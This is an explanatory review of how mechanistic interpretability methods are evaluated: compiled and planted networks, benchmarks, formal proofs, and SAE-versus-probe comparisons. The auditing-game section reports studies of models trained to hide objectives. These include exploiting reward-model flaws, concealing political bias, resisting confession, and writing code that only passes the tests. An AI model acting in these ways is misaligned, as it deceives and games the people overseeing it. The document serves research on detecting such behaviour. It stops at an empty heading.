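When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2, they have no known mechanism to compare it with. If they already know a model's mechanism, they can check which parts a method found, which it missed and which it reported by mistake. *Tracr* (2023) compares interpretability research without such models to inventing a microscope lens and never trying it on a familiar shape.

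Researchers can build a network around an algorithm of their choice, or train a hidden behaviour into a model and ask others to find it. They can also study networks small enough that a mathematical proof can test a proposed explanation.

### Networks built around a chosen algorithm

Tracr is a compiler that takes a short program in RASP, a language designed to describe what transformers can compute, and calculates weights that make a transformer run the program. Researchers know where the network stores every variable because the compiler put it there. But the weights do not come from training, and nobody expects to compile a full language model this way.

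*InterpBench* (2024) uses compiled networks as specifications for trained ones. The researchers matched the heads and MLPs of a compiled network to those of an ordinary transformer, then trained the transformer so that patching any of these parts changes the output just as it would in the compiled network. This training determines what each part does but not its exact weights. The collection has 85 such networks, plus one trained to follow a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task with Mary and John.

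### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on the same tasks and prompt pairs. The benchmark has one track for finding circuits and one for finding variables. The tasks include IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B.

In the circuit track, each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. Let $f(k)$ be the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the connections. The benchmark calculates two scores:

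$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(k)\right| dk$$

CPR is high when the circuits do the task well, and CMD is low when they behave like the full model. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.3 at every size, its CPR would be 1.3 and its CMD 0.3.

Only one model in the benchmark has a known circuit, a network trained for IOI in the style of InterpBench. On it, Mueller and colleagues measured how often a method scores a connection in the circuit higher than one outside it, where 0.5 is chance. The table compares some of the results with those for GPT-2 on the same task. EAP and EAP-IG are the fast gradient-based approximations of patching.

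| Method | CMD on GPT-2 (lower is better) | Score on the known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Across all the tasks and models, EAP-IG with averaging over inputs did best. Exact patching, which the other methods only approximate, had the best score on GPT-2. Surprisingly, on the known circuit it ranked the true connections below the others more often than not, a problem that the GPT-2 result did not reveal. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts, because exact patching is slow, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. The last column comes from a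 single network, so it can't establish a general ranking of methods.

In the other track, researchers start from a proposed algorithm and look for where the model stores one of the algorithm's variables. For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a one, and adding 30 and 47 does not. If they have found the variable for carrying, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the proposed algorithm to learn directions in the model's activations, did best overall. On multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2-2B, it located the variable for the right answer's position with an average accuracy of 77% across layers. Choosing individual entries of the activation vector gave 63%, and choosing features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) gave 51%.

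No method did well at finding the variable for carrying. The best result was 65% in Llama, and results in Gemma were at chance. Mueller and colleagues say these models may lack such a variable or may store it non-linearly. In a natural model, they cannot tell whether the search failed or the proposed algorithm was wrong.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports the results of other researchers' entries to the benchmark. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects helped to find circuits, and non-linear methods were much better at finding variables. The improvement from non-linear methods is harder to interpret, because Sutter and colleagues showed that flexible non-linear maps can match even an untrained network to an algorithm.

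### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and others try to identify it. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward model, which scores answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams had three days to find the hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not. The successful teams used SAEs, but they also searched the training data and tested the model's behaviour, so the game does not show how much interpretability contributed.

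Human teams can't repeat the same game once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an AI agent and the single model with 56. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Each behaviour has four versions, which combine two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess. The researchers taught the behaviour with either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained the model not to confess by either showing it only evasive answers or also penalising confessions.

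The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could chat with the target and use one extra tool, and then it made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another language model write many varied text openings for the target to continue, and it needed no access to the target's activations.

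Tools that used the activations had mixed results. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with penalties for confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. SAEs helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and the agent identified this in one of 16 runs without SAEs and eight of 16 with them. With activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the agent identified it in 14 of 16.

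Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal relevant evidence without helping the agent to identify the behaviour. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it:

1. **The agent did not use the tool enough.** In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it.
2. **The tool distracted the agent.** Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it did not have. The agent then followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%.
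3. **The agent did not know what the evidence meant.** One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. An SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding.

The success rates therefore measure the agent as well as the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

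### From an explanation to a guarantee

If researchers understand a network, they should be able to work out how accurate it is without running it on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a test, using 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but requires no understanding of how the network works.

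The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. To turn an explanation like this into a guarantee, researchers use it to build a simplified network that takes little compute to check. They then calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the simplified network's, and count an input as correct only if the right answer would still have the highest logit in the worst case.

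Suppose the right answer leads by 5 logits in the simplified network. If the real network can reduce this lead by at most 3, its answer must also be right. If it could reduce the lead by as much as 6, the proof counts the input as wrong, even though the real network may answer correctly. The guaranteed accuracy can therefore be lower than the real network's accuracy, but never higher.

The explanation can also reduce the number of inputs to check. Attention computes a weighted average of what it copies, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them alone. If the network is right on every input made up of 50, the final 7 and at most one other value from the list (50, 12, 31, 7), it is also right on the full list. A proof using this argument guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3% and needed about four million times fewer operations than checking every input. A shorter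 proof that also used the way attention grows with the size of the number guaranteed 70.2%.

Gross and colleagues could not shorten the proofs much further without losing the guarantee. The head's attention depends on a product of several matrices, which is one simple pattern plus a small remainder. When they simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the errors would combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't build up, and this could be a more serious problem in networks with many layers.

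### Two explanations of the same networks

Guarantees of this kind helped settle a dispute about networks that combine permutations. A permutation is a way to reorder objects, and doing two in a row has the same effect as some single permutation. The 120 permutations of five objects form the group $S_5$. A network with one hidden layer receives two of them, $x$ and $y$, and has to output the permutation $z$ that combines them.

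Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network does this with matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix $\rho(x)$ to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. On this account, the network multiplies $\rho(x)$ by $\rho(y)$ and gives each candidate $z$ the score

$$\text{tr}\left(\rho(x)\,\rho(y)\,\rho(z)^{-1}\right)$$

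where tr is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The score is highest for the right answer. Chughtai and colleagues supported their explanation with ablations.

Stander and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), studied the same kind of network and described a process of elimination. They found that neurons respond to cosets, which are classes of permutations such as all those that move object 2 to position 4. The inputs to one neuron might cancel out when the combined permutation is in this class. Otherwise, the neuron activates and supports the answers outside the class. Together, many neurons rule out all but one answer.

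In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found both patterns in the networks but considered neither explanation complete. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the hidden neurons multiply matrices, and the coset explanation fits many choices of weights, including some that would make a network perform badly.

Their own explanation connects the two. The matrices in the networks move a small set of vectors onto one another. For $S_5$, one such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. For the permutations of four objects, a set can form the corners of a tetrahedron. The network has one or more neurons for each pair of vectors in the set. If this explanation is exactly right, the scores depend only on how a candidate differs from the right answer, so checking one pair of inputs covers all 14,400.

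They trained 100 networks on $S_5$ and calculated a guaranteed accuracy for each:

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | Not applicable |
| Sets of vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average guarantee was 50.4% because about half the networks had guarantees near 100% and most of the rest had guarantees of 0%. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation, for example because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Among the 55 networks without such a defect, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The proof had therefore helped the researchers find networks they did not yet understand, even though all 100 showed the patterns from both earlier papers.

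A guarantee of 0% is weaker evidence against the coset explanation than it appears, because Wu, Jaburi and colleagues had to assume the worst in their proof about everything the explanation left open. They acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic. But they also took a network that could not work by cosets and repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used as evidence for the coset explanation. The effects were in the same direction as before, so these interventions could not be used to distinguish a right explanation from a wrong one.

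The new explanation also shows why networks learn one of the two four-dimensional matrix representations of $S_5$ much more often than the other, a puzzle from the earlier work. The common one needs at least five vectors, and therefore 25 neurons, while the rare one needs ten vectors and 100 neurons. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) gives a mathematical theory of how such networks learn these representations.

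The dispute also matters for claims about universality. McCracken and colleagues cite the coset patterns when extending their account of modular addition to permutations. The patterns exist in both kinds of network, but they do not form a full algorithm in the permutation networks.

### How far the proofs have scaled

Researchers have since extended these proofs to somewhat more complex networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explained the MLP in networks that perform modular addition. Earlier work had either left the MLP unexplained or described it by listing its output for every input. The MLP's neurons together approximate an integral, which gives a quick way to bound the network's error.

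All of these proofs required people to work out the mechanism by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this step with a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that uses a single dictionary for many layers. The proof goes through the model one layer at a time. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ is the largest possible error after one layer, then the error after the next is at most

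$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + r_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input and $r_l$ is the error that the layer's own approximation adds. If each layer could triple an error, a first error of 0.01 could reach 0.81 after four more layers, even if those layers added none of their own. The researchers tried the method on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They obtained useful guarantees for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

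Other researchers have tried to prove narrower claims about larger models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculated an upper limit on an SAE's error in reconstructing GPT-2's activations when words are replaced with synonyms. The limit was higher in later layers. Retraining one SAE to lower the limit reduced it by about 90%, but even then only two or three of the SAE's 20 most active features were guaranteed to remain in the top 20. The SAE may not be the only cause of this instability, since replacing a single word changed GPT-2's own prediction in 21% of cases.

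Ladner and Althoff had to treat each layer separately because the software for such proofs can't yet handle a whole language model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which finds circuits with provable guarantees, has the same limitation. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a mechanism persists for inputs close to a given one, and has done this across four layers of a synthetic transformer.

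### Whether planted mechanisms are easier to find

A method that finds a planted mechanism might fail on one learned in training. This concern is justified for compiled networks. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to reconstruct programs from the weights that Tracr compiled them into. It recovered more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs did the same thing as the original. They attribute this success to the simple form of compiled weights. Even small trained networks can be hard to explain, as the incomplete explanations of the $S_5$ networks show.

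The main worry about tests with hidden behaviours is that researchers usually plant the behaviours by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Minder and colleagues found that this training leaves an obvious trace in the model's activations. The average difference between these activations and the original model's often reveals the behaviour.

Researchers cannot compare planted behaviours with natural ones directly, because the correct explanation of a natural behaviour is not known in advance, including when developers investigate real incidents. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) instead planted the same behaviours in different ways. The behaviours were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They applied seven training methods to two models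 with about a billion parameters, and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often.

The most realistic training method added the behaviour to the data for one of the model's original training stages. Activation oracles identified the behaviour only 10.8% of the time in these models, compared with an average of 41.1% across all seven methods. The rate was 16.3% for models that learned the behaviour by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. This is good evidence that the usual methods make behaviours too easy to find. But mixing in unrelated training data, which should also be more realistic, made the oracles less accurate in two comparisons, more accurate in two and about the same in four. The ranking of the training methods also changed with the behaviour and the base model.

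Unrealistic training can also make a behaviour harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out that narrow training often damages a model's other abilities. They examined 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues with the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into the words they would favour as output. The lens revealed more of the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76.

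Wang, Bau and Wallace trained models to make biased medical decisions and used a tool to read their activations. The tool revealed more about a racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but less about a gender bias in models that had kept more of their general chat ability (−0.40). These are only correlations, but they suggest that damage from the training may sometimes explain a tool's poor result on a planted behaviour.

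## Comparisons with simpler methods

In *AuditBench*, the tool that helped most to uncover hidden behaviours did not use the model's activations. Other researchers have tested more directly whether looking inside a model is worth the effort, by comparing an interpretability method with a simpler one on a task with a measurable result, such as recognising harmful requests. Most of these studies concern sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, but if the SAE's features are close to the true ones, they should be useful for some tasks.

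### Probes on 113 datasets

An ordinary linear probe can use every entry of an activation vector, so it may learn patterns that go with the right answer only in the training examples. If SAE features correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses just a few of them should have less opportunity to do this. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on the front page.

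For each question, they recorded the activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of every text. They then trained a probe on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They compared it with an ordinary probe on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers. They scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that it gives a random "yes" example a higher score than a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1.

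With so many datasets, some SAE probe is bound to score best on a few by luck. The researchers therefore chose the method with the best validation score for each dataset, and only then measured its performance on the test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them slightly lowered the average test score.

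Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement when training data were scarce or imbalanced, even though they had a better chance of helping there. This held at every setting the researchers tested, from 2 to 1,024 training examples and from 5% to 95% "yes" examples. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels. Validation on wrong labels would be misleading, so they compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary probe, which did better on average.

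The ordinary probe also did better on eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts. In one, the task was to recognise the phrase "living room", and the test texts were translated into French. A single SAE feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. The feature was easy to understand, but it was active on the English phrase and not at all on the French one, so it did not detect the idea of a living room.

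An earlier study by Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a dataset about biological weapons. It used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of only its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the baseline use the whole text too, by learning how much weight to put on each token, and the share fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent wins had therefore depended on limiting the baseline to the last token.

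### Detecting harmful requests

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) ran a more detailed test on one safety task. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise when a user wants help with something harmful. They labelled such requests "harmful" even if a jailbreak succeeded and the model complied.

The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some had jailbreaks added, and others looked harmful but had a harmless purpose, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. Another 3,850 prompts came from other collections and used jailbreaks and disguises not found in the training set. The researchers expected ordinary probes to perform better on prompts like those in training, and SAE probes to perform better on the new ones.

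The ordinary probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on new ones. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, SAE probes were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suspected that the SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so they trained them further on chats, but this closed only about half the gap. The result contributed to the team's decision to give SAE research a lower priority.

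The failure may have occurred because the SAE lacks features that the task needs. The SAE may have features for misleading patterns as well as relevant ones, in which case using only a few features gives no protection against the misleading ones. Or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect SAE. Smith and colleagues think several of these explanations are probably true, and they are no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat an ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts.

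Sam Marks, who worked on the auditing game with the hidden objective, made a similar objection in the discussion under the post. Marks thought the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. He suggested that a fairer test would let people read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a tool for understanding models should help with tasks people care about, and that such a large gap means the SAE failed to find the right concept, whatever the reason. The objection limits what we can conclude from the experiment about the quality of the features, but someone who needs to detect harmful requests today should still use the ordinary probe.

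### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in a text and for making a model write about it. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. The methods that needed training received 144 labelled examples per concept, written by language models.

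To measure steering, the researchers had a language model rate each response from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. They combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/\text{concept} + 1/\text{instruction} + 1/\text{fluency}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives a score of 0. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" whatever the user asks. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. The table shows average results.

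| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not applicable |

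LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, learns one direction for both tasks together. The difference between averages, the usual way to make a steering vector, beat the SAE on both tasks, although its steering score was also far below that of prompting.

The low detection score for SAEs is partly due to the automatic descriptions of their features. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions tend to focus on individual words and miss more abstract properties. When they used the labelled examples to choose a feature instead, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That is only slightly better than the 0.914 scored by a classifier that counted words and did not use the model.

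Choosing features by how well they detect a concept did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering.

### Why good reconstruction and readable features are not enough

SAEs learn to reconstruct activations, and most of what an activation contains has nothing to do with any particular task. Let $h$ be an activation, $\hat{h}$ its reconstruction and $e = h - \hat{h}$ the error. A probe with direction $w$ reads

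$$w \cdot h = w \cdot \hat{h} + w \cdot e$$

The reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be small overall and still contain most of the information a probe uses. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 1,000, and the difference between harmful and harmless requests accounts for 5 of it. An SAE that explains 99% of the variance leaves 10 unexplained, which could include all 5.

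Smith and colleagues measured this loss by training ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstructions. With the original SAE, these probes scored about 0.002 lower than probes on the real activations when the test prompts resembled the training prompts, and 0.048 lower when they didn't. In this case, the information missing from the reconstructions mattered mostly for generalisation.

An SAE also can't add information, since it computes its features from the activations. It can help a probe only by presenting the information in a form that makes the right rule easier to learn than the wrong ones. This requires features that match the task, which neither a low reconstruction error nor a readable description guarantees. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely large dictionary could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature.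 Such a dictionary would contain a separate entry for each activation and wouldn't explain any of them.

Description scores have a similar weakness, because trivial features, such as one for the word "Tuesday", get high scores. In an average over all features, many of these can hide a few uninterpretable ones that account for most of the activity. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often. Even then, a feature can score highly because its description fits, yet fail to cover the concept someone wants to detect, as in the "living room" example.

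### Which SAE is best depends on the measure

SAEBench was an attempt to measure more of what people want from SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues used its eight measures to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. One measure is the usual proxy, how well the model still predicts text when the reconstructions replace its activations. Others are closer to practical tasks. In spurious correlation removal, for example, the researchers take a classifier that has learned to rely on gender when identifying someone's profession, remove the features most associated with gender, and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising the profession.

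The rankings depended on the measure. Among SAEs with fewer than 100 active features per token, BatchTopK was best on the usual proxy and the Matryoshka design was near the bottom. But among SAEs with roughly 40 to 200 active features, Matryoshka was best on five of the eight measures, including spurious correlation removal and feature absorption.

A Matryoshka SAE trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, and each has to reconstruct the activations using only its own features. In the earlier example of absorption, the feature for words starting with S was inactive on "short" because a feature for "short" was active instead. If the feature for "short" exists only in the larger dictionary, the smaller one cannot use it, so the general feature has to be active on "short" too. Nesting makes the reconstruction slightly worse, but the general feature misses fewer of the words it should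 be active on.

Dictionary size also had mixed effects. Increasing it from about 4,000 to 65,000 features generally improved both the proxy and the description scores. But absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka, and most designs became worse at removing spurious correlations. Someone who looked only at reconstruction and readability would have chosen a larger dictionary and missed both problems.

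SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks. In its probing test, all the SAEs easily beat a baseline classifier that scored 0.65 using a single entry of the raw activation. This supports the claim that SAE features are more meaningful than individual entries, but it doesn't show that SAEs beat an ordinary probe, which uses all the entries at once.

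### Whether newer dictionaries do better

The three negative studies relied mainly on Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released in 2024, so they share its weaknesses. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests on Llama-3.1-8B with a different SAE collection. They also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

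The results for Matryoshka are more encouraging, although part of its lead comes from measures that later proved unreliable. Chanin tested spurious correlation removal on artificial data with known features, and a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When the test removed 500 features, scores also fell as the SAEs trained longer. A related measure, targeted probe perturbation, had the same problem.

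Chanin also trained four versions of Matryoshka with three seeds each, and on several measures a different version scored best with each seed. The most reliable practical measure was a version of the probing test that used the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. Chanin did not audit the absorption measure, so this criticism does not affect Matryoshka's advantage there. But less absorption does not necessarily make an SAE better than an ordinary probe, and SAEBench does not show that it does.

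Another proposal keeps the dictionary but replaces the encoder with sparse coding. An SAE's encoder calculates all the coefficients in one quick step, whereas sparse coding searches for the best few coefficients separately for each input. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compares the two methods using three concepts, two of which are active at a time. The training data included the first concept with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. SAEs failed on the missing combination, even when trained with the correct coefficients. Sparse coding recovered all three concepts.

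The paper also finds that ordinary linear probes can fail on new combinations when there are more concepts than dimensions. With three concepts in two dimensions, a probe for the first concept usually has to respond to at least one of the others, because no direction is at right angles to both of them unless those two lie along the same line. However, this was a toy example, and in the tests on real language models the ordinary probes generalised better.

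### Better labels for steering

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs because it used poor descriptions of their features. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others. They kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, after removing rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the output.

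With these labels, SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B came close to the AxBench score for LoRA, about 0.6, on several of the sites, though prompting was still better. A random sample of features with their old descriptions did about as badly as in AxBench. Selecting features for their effect on the output contributed little to the improvement, so a feature that accurately detects a topic can often be used to steer towards it too. In AxBench, choosing features for how well they detected a topic had brought no such benefit.

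The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, because the LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts. Prompting also did better with the new labels, which suggests that they were easier, so LoRA might have improved too. The studies also differ in that AxBench started with a list of concepts and measured how well each method could produce them, while Jørgensen and Hansen started with the features and kept the ones that matched a tag well. Their result is good evidence that some SAE features have the effects their labels suggest, but there may be no feature for the particular concept a user wants to steer towards.

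### When the simple method came second

In several cases, researchers first found something with an SAE and only later showed that a simpler method could have found it. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts was active on question marks. All the harmful examples in their early dataset were instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions. They corrected this imbalance before running the comparison, which also helped the ordinary probe. They doubt they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes.

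Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with a dataset of human and AI-written text. An SAE feature that was active on punctuation could tell the two apart with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it too was most active on punctuation. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe a pattern in which early results favoured SAEs, but the advantage disappeared once they had worked hard on the baseline.

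These cases show that the simpler method was sufficient, but not that anyone would have thought to use it. An SAE also separates several patterns that a single probe would mix together, and websites already provide descriptions of many features. But someone has to train the SAE first, which takes a lot of compute, while a probe takes almost none.

One of their results still favours the SAE. A feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical text led the researchers to suspect errors in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the sentences with disputed labels, the single feature was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on the dataset. But the two were about equally accurate overall, so the feature must have done worse on the other sentences.

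### Finding concepts nobody asked for

All of the main comparisons began with a concept the researchers had already chosen. Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this is the wrong test. Probing and steering require a concept as input, but researchers who want to know what biases a model's output or what predicts a patient's health are still trying to find the concept. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it is hard to use for a concept nobody has thought of yet.

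The question marks and the punctuation are small examples of such discoveries. *AuditBench* is a stricter test, because the investigator did not know the hidden behaviour. SAEs helped in some cases, but generating text helped more overall, so SAEs also need to be compared with simpler methods when they are used for discovery.

Marks sees another use for SAEs, when the concept is known but no data isolate it. Suppose that, in the profession task, every available biography of a nurse is about a woman and every biography of a professor is about a man. More training on these data cannot teach a classifier to ignore gender. With an SAE, a person can inspect the features that the classifier relies on and remove those about gender, without any new labels. Marks and colleagues did this successfully, but deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too.

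Marks concludes that the task was easier than it had seemed and is less confident that the method will work on harder ones. The argument for the method still applies where there are no obvious words to delete, such as when a developer wants to know whether a model is saying what it believes or what it thinks the user believes. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would be common, since a developer willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could instead collect data that separate the two.

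## The dispute over what a single neuron means

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) largely because they believed that most neurons in a language model are unreadable. SAEs are an imperfect replacement because they lose part of each activation and their features vary with the seed and dictionary size, whereas the model's own neurons are fixed. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had been wrong to give up on neurons and that most neurons in current language models are readable. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped establish the older view. Over the next six weeks, other researchers published studies and replies, and two groups used almost the same measurement to support opposite headline claims.

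### Why many researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the early image-recognition network InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the same network in which information about cars seemed to spread into a group of neurons for dogs. They published it in 2020 in *Zoom In* as an example of superposition. In their interpretation, the network had run short of neurons and had stored information about cars among the dog neurons, where later layers could recover it.

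A small example shows how superposition could work. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network needs three features, A, B and C. It can give them three directions at 120° to one another:

$$A = (1, 0), \qquad B = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad C = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

If only A is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its scores along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a later layer that sets negative numbers to zero will recover A exactly. If A and B are both present, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the later layer finds the right features but at half their strength, an error called interference. The arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together. A researcher who looked only at the second neuron would see it go up for B and down for C, two features that might be unrelated.

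Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation of it. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes this distinction and reserves "superposition" for networks that represent more features than their activations have dimensions. Neurons can look polysemantic without superposition. If two neurons store two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, even though each feature could have its own neuron.

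Early measurements on language models seemed to confirm that interpreting single neurons was hopeless. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a 14-point rubric. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used a language model to describe neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

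### Rereading the early evidence

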